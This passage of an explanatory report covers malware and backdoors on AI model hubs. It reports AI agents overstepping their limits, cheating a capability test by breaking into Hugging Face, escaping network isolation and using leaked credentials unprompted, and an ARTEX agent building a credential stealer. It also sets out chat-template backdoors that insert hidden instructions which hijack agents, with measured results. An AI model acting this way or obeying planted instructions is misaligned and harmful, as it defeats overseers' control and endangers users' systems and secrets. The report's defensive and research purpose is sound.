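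Many developers also misunderstand the setting. Siddiq and colleagues read 612 posts and code discussions about it and its equivalent in PyTorch Hub. Many users thought the setting only let the library read a model's descriptive data, and some confused it with pinning. Others understood the risk and refused to switch it on, or avoided it by copying the model's files and editing them by hand.

### How many models bring their own code

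Siddiq and colleagues counted how many repositories on five hubs carry code of this kind. They included a repository if the hub had labelled it "custom code" or it contained a Python file with one of the names that loading libraries look for. They included every repository on OpenMMLab, a small collection of image-recognition models with its own loading library. They also checked which hubs documented any automatic scanning of uploads as of October 2025.

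| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Share | Automatic scanning documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 | 1.74% | Yes |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 | 3.20% | No |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 | 4.65% | No |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% | No |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% | No, but maintainers review each model |

Repositories with custom code make up a small share of Hugging Face, but the number of new ones rises sharply in some months. It peaked at 4,898 in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen-3. A stranger's repository with unfamiliar code attracts less attention in such a month.

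Many repositories contain old scripts that no library runs, so Siddiq and colleagues kept only the files that a loading library could reach from its usual starting points. This left 67,009 of 128,487 Python files. They searched these for weaknesses with three code-analysis programs, and for known malware with YARA, which compares files with a list of signatures.

YARA flagged 2,562 of the Hugging Face repositories, or 7% of those with custom code, but 83% of the matches came from a signature for a 3D graphics format. Most of the others were for code that mentions virtual machines. Siddiq and colleagues do not regard these matches as clear evidence of malware. However, a signature search can only find malware that resembles what its signatures describe, and their data end in September 2025, a year before the first of the autumn campaigns.

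### The fake Qwen2 models

In October 2026 the security company Pluto Security described 31 malicious repositories published by seven Hugging Face accounts. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) summarizes the findings. The repositories were disguised as tiny versions of Qwen2, the kind that developers load to test whether a server works. The attacker targeted people who run models on graphics processor (GPU) servers through Xinference or GPUStack, two programs that manage such servers. GPUs are also good at mining cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations in return for newly issued coins.

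The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Its loading code installed a miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. It removed miners that other criminals had left on the machine. Some versions in the campaign also opened a reverse shell.

The campaign began in September and came in two waves. Pluto discovered the first because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. After complaints, Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the linked accounts. Within days, another 19 repositories appeared. If Pluto's total of 31 includes them, the first wave had at most 12. The attacker later added a version that could break out of a container, the isolated environment in which many servers run a program, and take over the server.

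By 28 October, qwen2-tiny had 28,412 of the campaign's just over 32,000 downloads. The other 30 repositories averaged about 120 each. Hugging Face had blocked qwen2-tiny by the time Antipov's article appeared on 31 October, but a copy from another account was still available.

Pluto attributes the campaign to a Chinese-speaking attacker who wanted money. The code comments were in simplified Chinese, the control servers were on Alibaba Cloud, and the hours of activity were consistent with this attribution. Any of this evidence could be faked, and nobody has identified the person or group. The motive is much clearer than the identity because the main payload was designed to make money.

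### Why the scanners passed the files

Hugging Face's automatic checks did not flag the threat. According to Antipov, the scanners from JFrog and another security company, Protect AI, looked for known malware and dangerous file formats. Qwen2-tiny contained neither. A Python script is ordinary text, and a new script that downloads and starts a program matches no signature until somebody adds one for it.

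Siddiq and colleagues had found this blind spot at least eight months earlier. They ran four of the scanners that Hugging Face's users and staff rely on, including ClamAV and Picklescan, on the repositories they had collected. None of the four reported anything in the code that runs when a model loads. These tools mainly inspect saved model files, such as pickles, and largely ignore the scripts beside them.

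A scanner that flagged every script that runs system commands would also flag scripts by honest authors. On PyTorch Hub, the weakness that one of the analysis programs found most often was code that could let someone inject system commands, partly because models there use such commands so often. On Hugging Face, another program found 494 uses of a Python function that runs text as code. A reliable check would have to work out what a script is for, or run it in isolation and watch what it does. As of October 2025, none of the five hubs isolated custom code while a model loaded.

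The existing warnings leave the decision to the user. Hugging Face displays a banner on models that need trust_remote_code, but the sample code that users copy from model pages has no warning next to the setting. ModelScope warns users only after they download the model.

### Checking the downloads against the earnings

In the earlier cases, download counts were almost the only measure of reach. A miner's reach can also be measured by the coins it earns and the machines that appear while it runs. Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in the cryptocurrency Pearl. It also saw nine machines, probably from one computing cluster, start mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later, possibly because an administrator intervened.

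If each of the 28,412 downloads had infected a separate machine, the average machine would have earned the attacker less than 18 cents. How many machines the $5,000 really represents depends on how much each earned per day and how long it ran. The daily earnings in this table are assumptions, chosen to cover a wide range:

| Assumed earnings per machine | Machines needed if each mined for six minutes | For one day | For 30 days |
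|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 a day | 12,000,000 | 50,000 | 1,667 |
| $1 a day | 1,200,000 | 5,000 | 167 |
| $10 a day | 120,000 | 500 | 17 |

Six minutes cannot have been the typical mining time. Even at $10 a day per machine, the attacker would have needed 120,000 machines mining for six minutes each to earn $5,000, and that is almost four times the number of downloads in the whole campaign. Some machines must have mined for much longer, so their owners either did not notice or did not act quickly.

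The attacker's earnings also make 28,000 lasting infections unlikely. At $1 a day each, that many machines would have earned $28,000 on the first day. The miner restarted itself and posed as a system process, so the attacker evidently meant it to run for weeks. If it usually ran that long, the number of infected machines was probably in the tens or hundreds, unless the typical machine earned very little.

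This estimate is uncertain because the attacker may have had other wallets, the value of the coins may have changed, and some of the money could have come from machines infected in another way. The earnings also limit only the total mining time, so many machines could each have mined for an hour or two. They don't reflect computers that ran the reverse shell but not the miner.

The nine machines help explain how the download count could far exceed the number of infections. One operator can start the same model on a whole cluster, and each machine may request the settings file separately. Because qwen2-tiny contained no model, loading it would normally have failed after the payload ran, and software that retries automatically could have added a download with every attempt. The attacker may also have inflated the count with a script, as somebody very likely did for the fake Privacy Filter.

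The known harm was modest. The owners of the machines paid for the electricity or the rented servers, which probably cost them more than the $5,000 the attacker received, since mining on rented GPUs is rarely profitable. Anyone whose server ran a version with the reverse shell may have lost more. Removing the miner does not necessarily remove the attacker's access, so victims were advised to search for other traces and replace every password and key the server could reach.

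### An AI agent that published a credential stealer

On 24 November 2026, JFrog reported a campaign that an AI agent had apparently built, uploaded and tested. The agent was ARTEX, a program that uses a language model to attack computer systems. Two weeks earlier, *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (Ofonagoro, 2026) had covered research by the security company Check Point on criminals' use of ARTEX. ThreatRoundup summarises JFrog's findings in detail.

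The first fake, llama-3.2-1b-tuned, came from a new account and contained a credential-stealing program instead of a working model. The agent had set up three ways for the program to run: the auto_map entry pointed to it, two pickle files contained it, and the chat template tried to escape the restricted engine that normally runs such templates. PyTorch 2.6 and later block the pickles by default, and Transformers blocks the template attack, though some other server programs do not. Users of up-to-date software were therefore exposed mainly if they enabled trust_remote_code.

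The program collected the container's environment variables, where many companies keep the passwords and keys that a service needs. It also looked for the access token for Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of servers. It then uploaded the results to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, using a password-like token that the agent had written into the code.

Uploading stolen data to Hugging Face is hard to spot, because a server that loads models has a good reason to contact the site. The attacker also did not need to run a separate server to receive the data. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) had already described an attacker who distributed malware from Hugging Face and then began storing stolen data in private datasets there. A company can block this route by letting its servers download from the hub but not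 upload to it, as ThreatRoundup recommends.

The payload first ran 14 seconds after the upload, when the agent tested the model on its own machine. As designed, it sent the machine's secrets to Hugging Face. These included the operator's key for a language model service, a database password and the agent's list of tasks. They showed that the agent was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, bought through a reseller, and that it was also operating a phishing server and a pool of relays for disguising internet traffic.

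The agent then uploaded nine deliberately malformed repositories to see how a loading program would react. Five hours after the first fake, the same account, by then renamed, published mistral-7b-utterance. This repository had no weights or pickle files for a scanner to inspect, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Its loading code searched for folders and database settings that seem to belong to one model-serving platform, so the operator may have had a specific target.

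Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day. Two were fake models, nine were the malformed tests, and two were for storing stolen data. Both storage repositories were empty, and JFrog found no sign that any real victim's machine had reported back.

The operator's identity and exact aim are unknown. An authorised security test could look similar from the outside, and some markers in the code suggest trial runs. But the phishing server and relays make a criminal purpose more likely, and the payload was a working credential stealer either way.

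### What the agent did to the cost

The campaign suggests that fake models are cheap to produce. The account was free, and Hugging Face hosted both the models and the space for stolen data. The operator had to pay for the language model, but within a day the agent had published one fake, run nine tests and produced a second fake that avoided the pickle scan. A skilled person could have done the same work in a day, but using an agent saves labour, and one operator could run several at once. Any more exact estimate of the cost would be guesswork because it is unclear how much the human contributed.

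Taking down accounts is a weaker defence when campaigns are cheap to run. It hurts an attacker who has spent months building a reputation, but an agent can register another account and start again the same afternoon. The fake Qwen2 campaign returned within days, apparently without needing an agent. A return of $5,000 may also be enough to justify a campaign if it costs almost nothing to run.

The agent did not solve the harder problem of getting people to use its models, and nobody else is known to have loaded either fake before Hugging Face disabled it. The self-infection also shows that an attack made with little effort can be careless, and it gave investigators evidence about the operator that they would rarely get from a human attacker.

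### A flaw that bypassed the setting

Both autumn attackers depended on users who had turned on trust_remote_code. Until March 2026, some users who had left it off were also exposed. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes a flaw in Transformers (CVE-2026-4372) that let a settings file run an attacker's code even when trust_remote_code was off.

The flaw came from a feature added to Transformers in March 2025 that downloads kernels, small compiled routines that speed up parts of the network such as attention. Kernels come as Python packages in their own repositories on the hub. An internal field in the library's settings recorded which kind of attention to use, and if it contained a repository's address, the library downloaded the package and imported it.

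Model authors were not supposed to control this field, but Transformers copied every entry in a settings file into its internal settings without checking whether the entry belonged there. An attacker could therefore add one line with the address of a malicious package. The developers had partly foreseen the danger. The library cleaned the public version of the field when it read a file and removed the internal version when it wrote one, but it did not remove the internal version when it read one.

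The attack worked only on versions from 4.56.0, released on 29 August 2025, through the last 5.2 release, and only if the user had installed the optional kernels package. The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable, but Pluto Security found that releases before 4.56.0 lacked the code that made the attack possible.

| Date | Event |
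|---|---|
| 29 August 2025 | Hugging Face releases the first vulnerable version |
| February 2026 | Pluto reports the flaw to Hugging Face |
| 4 March 2026 | Hugging Face releases the repaired version, 5.3.0 |
| 24 May 2026 | The public vulnerability record appears |
| 4 June 2026 | Pluto publishes its findings |

Hugging Face repaired the flaw quickly. According to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026), the new version keeps such values away from the kernel loader and asks for the user's consent before it loads an untrusted kernel. But Hugging Face announced the repair only in an inconspicuous line in its release notes, so for almost three months most users had no particular reason to update quickly. Pluto Security found that repaired versions did not overtake vulnerable ones in weekly downloads until 5 April. Nearly three months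 after the repair, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

Pluto counted 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in the six months before the repair, and news reports repeated the figure. It greatly overstates how many installations an attacker could have reached, because the optional kernels package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, less than 1% as many. Pluto replies that the package is common on GPU servers, which hold the most valuable credentials. That is a fair point about who was at risk, but it does not change how many installations were exposed.

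No public report describes an attacker using the flaw. Pluto's demonstration started a YouTube video on a test computer, and *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) also describes only proofs of concept. In September 2026, the GCVE record gave a probability of about 0.5% that attackers would exploit the flaw within the next 30 days. This estimate, from a statistical system called EPSS, was lower than those for roughly 60% of known flaws.

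An attack before the fix could have gone unnoticed, since the model would have loaded normally and without a warning. The extra line would have remained in the settings file, however, and SiliconANGLE reports Pluto's advice to search downloaded settings files for it. But an attacker who later deleted the repository would have removed the public copy.

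## Malware and hidden instructions in GGUF files, November 2026

Attacks on loading code largely did not affect people who run GGUF files at home, because programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio do not run Python from a model's repository. But in late November 2026, two Hugging Face accounts, Mir2k and timdedid, published working GGUF models with altered chat templates that made the models produce a harmful command. The command ran only if a user pasted it into Windows or an agent had permission to execute it.

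### Where the weights end in a GGUF file

In a GGUF file, the header, the metadata and the tensor table come before the weights. According to the format's specification, reproduced in Debian's *gguf.md*, the table lists each tensor's shape, number type and offset, which is its distance from the start of the weights. A program uses the offset to find a tensor, and the shape and number type to calculate its size. The header has no field for the total length of the file. If the weights start at byte 1,024, and the table lists one tensor of 4,096 bytes and another of 2,048 bytes directly after it, the model ends at byte 7,168. If the file is 10,000 bytes long, the last 2,832 bytes belong to no tensor. The program doesn't need to read them, so an attacker can store anything there.

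Anyone who has the start of the file and knows its total size can use the same arithmetic to calculate how many extra bytes the file contains.

### How a chat template adds unseen text

An ordinary chat template only marks who wrote each message. A poisoned template also inserts a message that the chat window does not show. This is usually a system message, which chatbot operators use for standing instructions. Developers train models to treat system messages as authoritative, so the model is likely to obey it.

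Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, define a version that acts only on certain inputs. Let m be the conversation, T the original template, τ a trigger phrase and π the hidden instruction. The altered template, T′, then works like this:

- T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ
- T′(m) = T(m), if it does not

Without the trigger phrase, the altered template gives the model the same text as the original, so a tester who never types the phrase sees no difference. The addition takes fewer than ten lines, and templates can run to hundreds. Filtering the user's message does not catch the hidden instruction, because the template adds it afterwards.

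In 2024 the developers of llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, fixed a flaw that let a template run programs on the computer. Fogel and colleagues point out that fully patched systems are still exposed to poisoned templates, which use only the ordinary features of the template language rather than a software flaw.

### The laboratory work of 2025 and 2026

Fogel (2025) had already demonstrated the attack in July 2025, in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, for Pillar Security, which sells protection against it. The demonstration left the weights of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini unchanged. The model behaved normally until someone asked it for a web page, then added a malicious script to the code.

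Fogel also found that Hugging Face's website displayed only the first GGUF file's template in a repository, although the other files could contain different ones. Hugging Face replied in June 2025 that this was a display issue, not a vulnerability. The makers of LM Studio answered that users are responsible for choosing models they can trust.

In January 2026, James Hodgkinson of the software company Splunk searched 156,838 GGUF models on Hugging Face for real cases of template poisoning. *Trust at Inference Time* calls it "a plausible but currently unexploited risk". The search was probably less complete than the number of models suggests. Hodgkinson reduced the data to roughly 50 distinct templates, whereas Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 on the hub in April. Hodgkinson's tool also read only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, so it would have missed a program stored at the end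 of a large one.

According to Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation*, Fogel teamed up with researchers at Fujitsu because a single altered model did not show that the attack would work on others. They tested 18 models from seven families, using an altered template that told the model to give plausible but wrong answers when the phrase "please answer precisely" appeared. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each of four conditions, with a clean or altered template and with or without the trigger phrase.

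| Model | Accuracy with the clean template and no trigger | Accuracy with the altered template and the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 96.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 90.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 92.8% | 29.6% |
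| Average of all 18 models | 89.6% | 14.8% |

The trigger alone, or the altered template alone, changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. In both the Llama and Qwen families, larger models followed the hidden instruction more completely. Fogel and colleagues found that models that follow instructions well are easier to misuse this way, though they do not claim to prove the cause.

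They also tried instructing models to include an attacker's web address in their answers. The models did so about 90% of the time when the address was in plain view, and less often when they had to hide or encode it. Three of the 18 models were also tested on four inference engines, the programs that load a model and produce its answers. The attack worked about equally well on all four, as expected, because each engine applies the template before the model runs.

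The results for agents were more mixed. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks, the hidden instruction hijacked the agent in 68.9% of triggered runs with GPT-OSS-20B and 60.9% with Mistral-8B, but only 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. The Qwen model often focused on the user's task or ran out of room while reasoning. A defence supplied with the benchmark made no measurable difference, because it marks suspicious text in the emails and web pages the agent reads, not in the template.

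In a separate demonstration, an agent used invented card details to buy two items from a mock shop. The trigger was the wording of the payment form, so the user did not have to type anything unusual. In all four runs that reached the form, the agent sent the card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face to test its scanners, then removed them. They show a completed scan of one model, an altered Phi-4, with no warning. The tests involved no real user's data.

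### The scan of 26 November

Düzgün's scan for the Malspark project covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, 226,310 of them held GGUF files, with 2.56 petabytes of weights in total. Düzgün looked for templates that add harmful instructions and for bytes after the last tensor. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the scan examined 572,184 templates without needing to run any of them.

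Such a search doesn't require downloading petabytes. The template and the tensor table come before the weights, so a scanner can spot both kinds of tampering from the start of each file and its total size. *本地AI模型暗藏木馬！Hugging Face驚見5個惡意GGUF模型、下載逾2400次* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, confirms that Malspark's free scanner, gguf-radar, can check models on the hub without downloading them in full.

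The scan found five malicious repositories, which by 27 November had 2,428 downloads between them:

| Repository | Downloads | What the attacker changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mir2k/Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF | 1,488 | Hidden Windows program and template |
| Mir2k/Inkling-2-Mini-Uncensored-GGUF | 458 | Hidden Windows program and template |
| Three timdedid repositories with "cyber" and "uncensored" in their names | 482 in total | Template |

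The count of five is a minimum for that day. The scan could not include repositories that had already disappeared, and it did not check the weights for tampering. Fogel and colleagues warn that an attacker who expects an inspection can disguise a template's purpose.

All five repositories advertised models without the usual refusals. Stokel-Walker had counted thousands of such models on the hub, so one more from an unfamiliar account would not stand out. People who want these models also tend to look outside official sources, because the original makers seldom publish them.

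### Mir2k: a trojan planted before its trigger

Mir2k was a new account that created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve of them stayed empty and were named after models people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B. The attacker may have wanted to hold those names until the real models came out and people began searching for them.

The other two repositories received working models on 22 and 24 November. Each file had an 11.47-megabyte Windows program after the last tensor, uncompressed in one file and compressed in the other. Compression removes the patterns that antivirus programs look for. The chat templates were still clean, so the hidden program had no way to start.

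On 26 November the attacker replaced both templates. The new ones contained a system message in French instructing the model to begin every answer with one line of PowerShell, the command language built into Windows. If the user pasted that line into PowerShell, it found the model file on the disk, copied out the hidden program and started it. Loading the model or chatting with it did not start the program.

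Düzgün named the program ollie. It is a remote-access trojan, which lets an attacker spy on and control a computer from afar. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), ollie copies passwords saved in Chrome, Edge and Brave, though it cannot read entries protected by Chrome's newer encryption. It also targets two kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, can record keystrokes, the screen and the webcam, and mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle. A scheduled task restarts ollie every ten minutes, and Windows crashes if the user ends ollie's process.

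Most of the program's size comes from a bundled copy of Tor, which hides where internet traffic goes and so makes the attacker's server hard to trace. ThreatRoundup mentions French-language traces but no link to a known group. The program also contains code meant to gain administrator rights, but it doesn't work.

Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the live files, possibly in part because of the files' size. According to KIberblick, Hugging Face's documentation gives a limit of 2 gigabytes for its virus scan, and a model with nine billion weights is usually larger than that even after heavy compression.

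### Two to four days from planting to arming

Mir2k's models were unarmed for only two to four days. Düzgün had found no earlier public report of an attacker who hides a program in a model file and switches on the template later. The attacker replaced each template twice on 26 November, about nine hours apart. The earlier version looked for the model file at one fixed place in the Downloads folder, while the later one searched the user's whole profile. The change looks like a repair to a trigger that had failed on many computers. The delay may simply have been the time it took to get the trigger working, although waiting also lets a clean template pass an early inspection while the download count grows.

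The delay also protected some people who had downloaded the models. Anyone who had downloaded a file before 26 November and kept it had the trojan on disk but not the instruction that would lead them to run it. The same would have been true of users who had pinned the model to its first version. Users whose software checked the hub for updates could have received the file containing the instruction without choosing to.

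No published figures show how many of the 2,428 downloads came after the change. Faisal reports that the total for all five repositories had reached 2,807 by 28 November, so at least 379 downloads came after it. Researchers who had read Düzgün's article the day before probably made some of these downloads.

Even an armed file could infect a computer only if the computer ran Windows, the user's software applied the file's template, the model followed the hidden instructions, and the user pasted the command. Many people paste commands that a model suggests, particularly when setting up software, but this one should have made many users suspicious because it appeared at the top of every answer, even those about cooking or history. No report identifies a victim, and the number of infected computers is unknown.

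### timdedid: a command aimed at coding agents

The account timdedid published three repositories on 21 and 22 November for people interested in computer security. One was labelled "qwen3.8", but all three held the same file, a Qwen3 model with only 1.7 billion weights.

When the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system directive. It told the model to use a PowerShell tool to fetch a script from a hacked WordPress site and run it in a hidden window. In a plain chat program, the directive could do nothing by itself because the model had no such tool. A coding agent often has one, and if its owner lets it run commands without approval, it can run the script without anyone being tricked into pasting anything.

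This is close to the conditional attack that Fogel and colleagues had measured. From an attacker's point of view, they recommend a trigger phrase that the intended victims use naturally but other people rarely use. Both groups commonly use "What is", so it would set off the template in almost any conversation, including a cautious user's first test.

The small model was also poorly suited to carrying out the hidden order. In the laboratory, Qwen3-8B did so in fewer than one in five AgentDojo runs, and a model about a fifth of its size would probably be less reliable at using tools. The comparison is rough, because fetching one script is simpler than many of the benchmark's tasks. Malspark could not obtain the script, so it is unclear what would have happened if the order had succeeded.

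### Malicious behaviour without tampered weights

These two campaigns come closest, among the documented attacks, to a model that behaves maliciously. Mir2k's models held a normal conversation and used it to persuade the user to infect their computer, while timdedid's were meant to misuse the access that an agent's owner had given them. The fake Qwen2 models contained no model, and the fake Privacy Filter did its harm through a script that the user started. PoisonGPT gave false answers, but it was a demonstration.

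The weights played no part in this. Restoring the original template would stop either model from producing the command, and gguf-radar can rebuild a clean file without changing the weights. The instruction was also in plain text that a person could read. A backdoor trained into the weights has no comparable text to read or remove, so it is much harder to find.

Fogel and colleagues recommend comparing the template in a downloaded file with the one the model's maker published. But many honest publishers adjust their templates, so a simple comparison would raise many false alarms. They therefore suggest that hubs look for three features together: a loop over the messages, a test for particular words from the user, and a system message that depends on that test. Timdedid's template has all three. Mir2k's command appeared in every answer and needed no trigger word, so a scanner would have to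 recognise the instruction itself.

Mir2k's attack aimed at ordinary theft, and the attacker used the model only to deliver the malware. Neither campaign tried to corrupt the answers people relied on, although the laboratory results show that a template can do that too. Both ended quickly. Düzgün found the armed templates on the day they appeared or the day after, and by 28 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories for breaking its content policy. In the French exercise, by contrast, the attacker had been inside the supplier's systems since before the crisis began.

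### The copy that stayed on Ollama

The files were still in circulation after Hugging Face disabled the repositories. Timdedid had also published its model in Ollama's library as timdedid/qwen3-1.7b-cyber. KIberblick found it still available there on 29 November, with 173 downloads.

KIberblick could identify the model without downloading it. Ollama publishes a manifest for each model that lists its files and their SHA-256 fingerprints. The model file's fingerprint matched the one in Düzgün's analysis, so the file still contained the poisoned template.

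A hub could run the same check on everything it stores as soon as another hub reports a malicious file. The check would catch exact copies like this one but miss a copy with even one byte changed, because its fingerprint would be different. Neither hub can recall the copies already on users' computers, in company caches or in private model stores. KIberblick advises searching those places by fingerprint as well as by name, because people often rename model files after downloading them.

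## Break-ins at the hub and stolen publishing rights

Mir2k and timdedid had to attract users to unknown repositories. An attacker who could change a trusted model at its real address, as Hertz's team could with Kokoro, would already have users. No public report describes such a change to a popular model. But between 2023 and 2026, several groups of researchers, an unknown intruder and a group of AI agents each obtained part of the access needed to make one.

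### What an attacker would need

The easiest way to break in is to steal a publisher's write token. A token is a string of characters that a program sends to the hub in place of a password. A read token lets the program download private models, while a write token lets it upload and replace files. Developers often leak tokens by publishing programs that contain them. Passkeys do not prevent this kind of theft, because whoever has the token can use it without logging in.

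An attacker could also break in through a flaw in one of the hub's own services. Hubs run services that convert models, preview datasets and host small apps, and these services open files from strangers. An attacker who takes over a service with a malicious file can use whatever tokens and permissions that service has.

An attacker with access to the hub's storage would not need a publisher's account. They could replace a file there directly, possibly without adding an entry to the repository's public history. But they would first have to get through the hub's internal defences.

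### The exposed tokens of 2023

In November 2023 the security company Lasso searched Hugging Face and GitHub for access tokens published by mistake. According to SecurityWeek, it found 1,681 working tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. Much of this access was probably read-only, but 655 of the tokens allowed writing, 77 of them to an organisation's repositories. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* mentions more than 600 accounts belonging to organisations like Google and Meta, but that figure looks like a confusion with the 655 users whose tokens allowed writing.

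An attacker could have done a lot of damage with even 77 tokens. The Decoder reports that Lasso had full access to the repositories of Llama, Bloom and Pythia, three widely used families of language models. Pythia comes from EleutherAI, and four months earlier Mithril had used a misspelling of that group's name because it could not upload to the real account. An attacker with one of these tokens might have been able to replace GPT-J itself. Lasso could also write to 14 datasets, so an attacker could have poisoned models that other people trained on them.

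No tampered model has been traced to these tokens, but they were publicly visible before Lasso found them, so others could have copied them first.

Tokens can also leak from the hub. In 2024 Hugging Face detected a break-in at Spaces, its app-hosting service, and suspected that the intruder had reached some of the passwords and keys stored there. The Stack reports that Hugging Face revoked a number of tokens and notified the affected users. It also abolished organisation-wide tokens, because they made it hard to trace who had done what. New tokens are "fine-grained" by default, so their owners can limit them to particular repositories or actions. This reduces the damage from a leaked token but does not prevent leaks.

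### The conversion service flaw of 2024

Hugging Face had built a service to help people move from pickle to safetensors. Anyone could enter the address of any public repository with a PyTorch model, and the service would convert the weights. A bot named SFconvertbot then sent the new file to the repository's owner as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or decline.

The service had to load a pickle to convert it, and it did so without restrictions. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, published in February 2024, showed that a malicious model could therefore run code inside the service. The company tested this on the live service and received a web request from the machine that had loaded its model. The same environment held the token for an official Hugging Face bot. HiddenLayer did not take the token, but an attacker could have used it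 to propose changes to every repository on the hub in the bot's name.

HiddenLayer also argued that an attacker could alter the service so that it tampered with every model it converted afterwards. It tested this on an imitation it had built. An attacker could also have used an altered service to steal the tokens of people who converted private repositories. That would have been more dangerous than a false proposal, because an attacker with a stolen write token could change a repository without anyone's approval.

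The owner's approval was a weak safeguard in any case. The proposals came from an official account and promised better security, and nobody can check a model's billions of numbers by eye. SFconvertbot had made 42,657 contributions by then. HiddenLayer looked at the ten most downloaded models from Google and the ten from Microsoft, and those that had accepted a file from the bot had 16.3 million downloads in a month. These downloads reflect how widely publishers trusted the bot, but they aren't evidence that anyone received an altered model. HiddenLayer saw no sign of tampering in the one Google model it discussed.

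A person cannot check a conversion by eye, but a program can compare the weights in the pickle and safetensors files, which should be identical because conversion should not change any of the model's numbers. Anyone could still run this comparison on models the bot converted before 2024, using a restricted loader for the pickle. The comparison would not detect an attack that replaced both files.

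HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the flaw before publishing, so that Hugging Face could close the service or add safeguards. HiddenLayer does not say what Hugging Face changed. Nobody is known to have altered a popular model through the service.

The security company Wiz found a similar weakness in the servers where Hugging Face runs models for its customers. According to Holmes's *Hugging Face Confronts a New Security Flaw; Creators Share Their AI Skepticism*, Wiz uploaded a language model with malicious code and could then read and edit other customers' private models. TechRadar's *Hugging Face says it fixed some worrying security issues* describes a second flaw, which could have let an attacker tamper with software packages run on such servers.

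### The intrusion of July 2026

The researchers at Lasso, HiddenLayer and Wiz stopped once they had demonstrated the problem. In July 2026, OpenAI models went much further. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could find and exploit software flaws. For the test, called ExploitGym, it ran the models as agents with some of their safeguards switched off. They were supposed to have no internet access, but they reached the internet through a service they were allowed to use.

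Hugging Face published its detailed report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, two weeks after the intrusion ended. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes the report's summary, which describes the break-in as an attempt to cheat on a test. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and broke in to get them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
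|---|---|
| 9 July | First agent action that Hugging Face could recover |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI informs Hugging Face that its models were probably responsible |
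| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this publicly |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes its detailed report |

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of them failed, and quotes a Hugging Face employee who found that the agents had only simulated every destructive command they sent to the company's cloud systems.

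OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of the production machines that process datasets. They gained the equivalent of administrator rights over one group of servers, obtained credentials for production systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, they also read one internal database and a file containing 136 keys.

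The only customer content they accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to the test, plus some search records. Dubach warns that the figure of five is easy to misread because it counts only customers' datasets and excludes everything internal.

### Could the agents have changed published models?

The 14 users' credentials offered the most direct route to tampering with models. OpenAI reports that the agent checked that the accounts could write to the hub and then shared the credentials with other agents. The agents could therefore have replaced any model those users were allowed to edit, without breaking into Hugging Face. The potential harm depends on who the users were, since a token might give access to a student's few unused experiments or to a large company's model with millions of downloads.

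OpenAI's agents had already used such tokens on 26 May, when they found six exposed ones during unrelated research work and used them to create a repository and a small app on Hugging Face. In September, CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reported that researchers who reviewed the activity described it as the hijacking of user accounts. OpenAI has no evidence that these events were connected to the July intrusion. Two and a half years after Lasso's search, working write tokens were still publicly exposed, and an AI agent could find and use them without being told to.

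The agents also obtained permission to change some of Hugging Face's own source code. This could have been more serious than access to a single model, because Hugging Face publishes the software that many people use to load models, and a malicious change to it could affect them whichever model they chose. It is unclear whether the agents' permissions covered any of that software. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the detailed report, says that an agent proposed a code change to test how the company's automated build system would respond.

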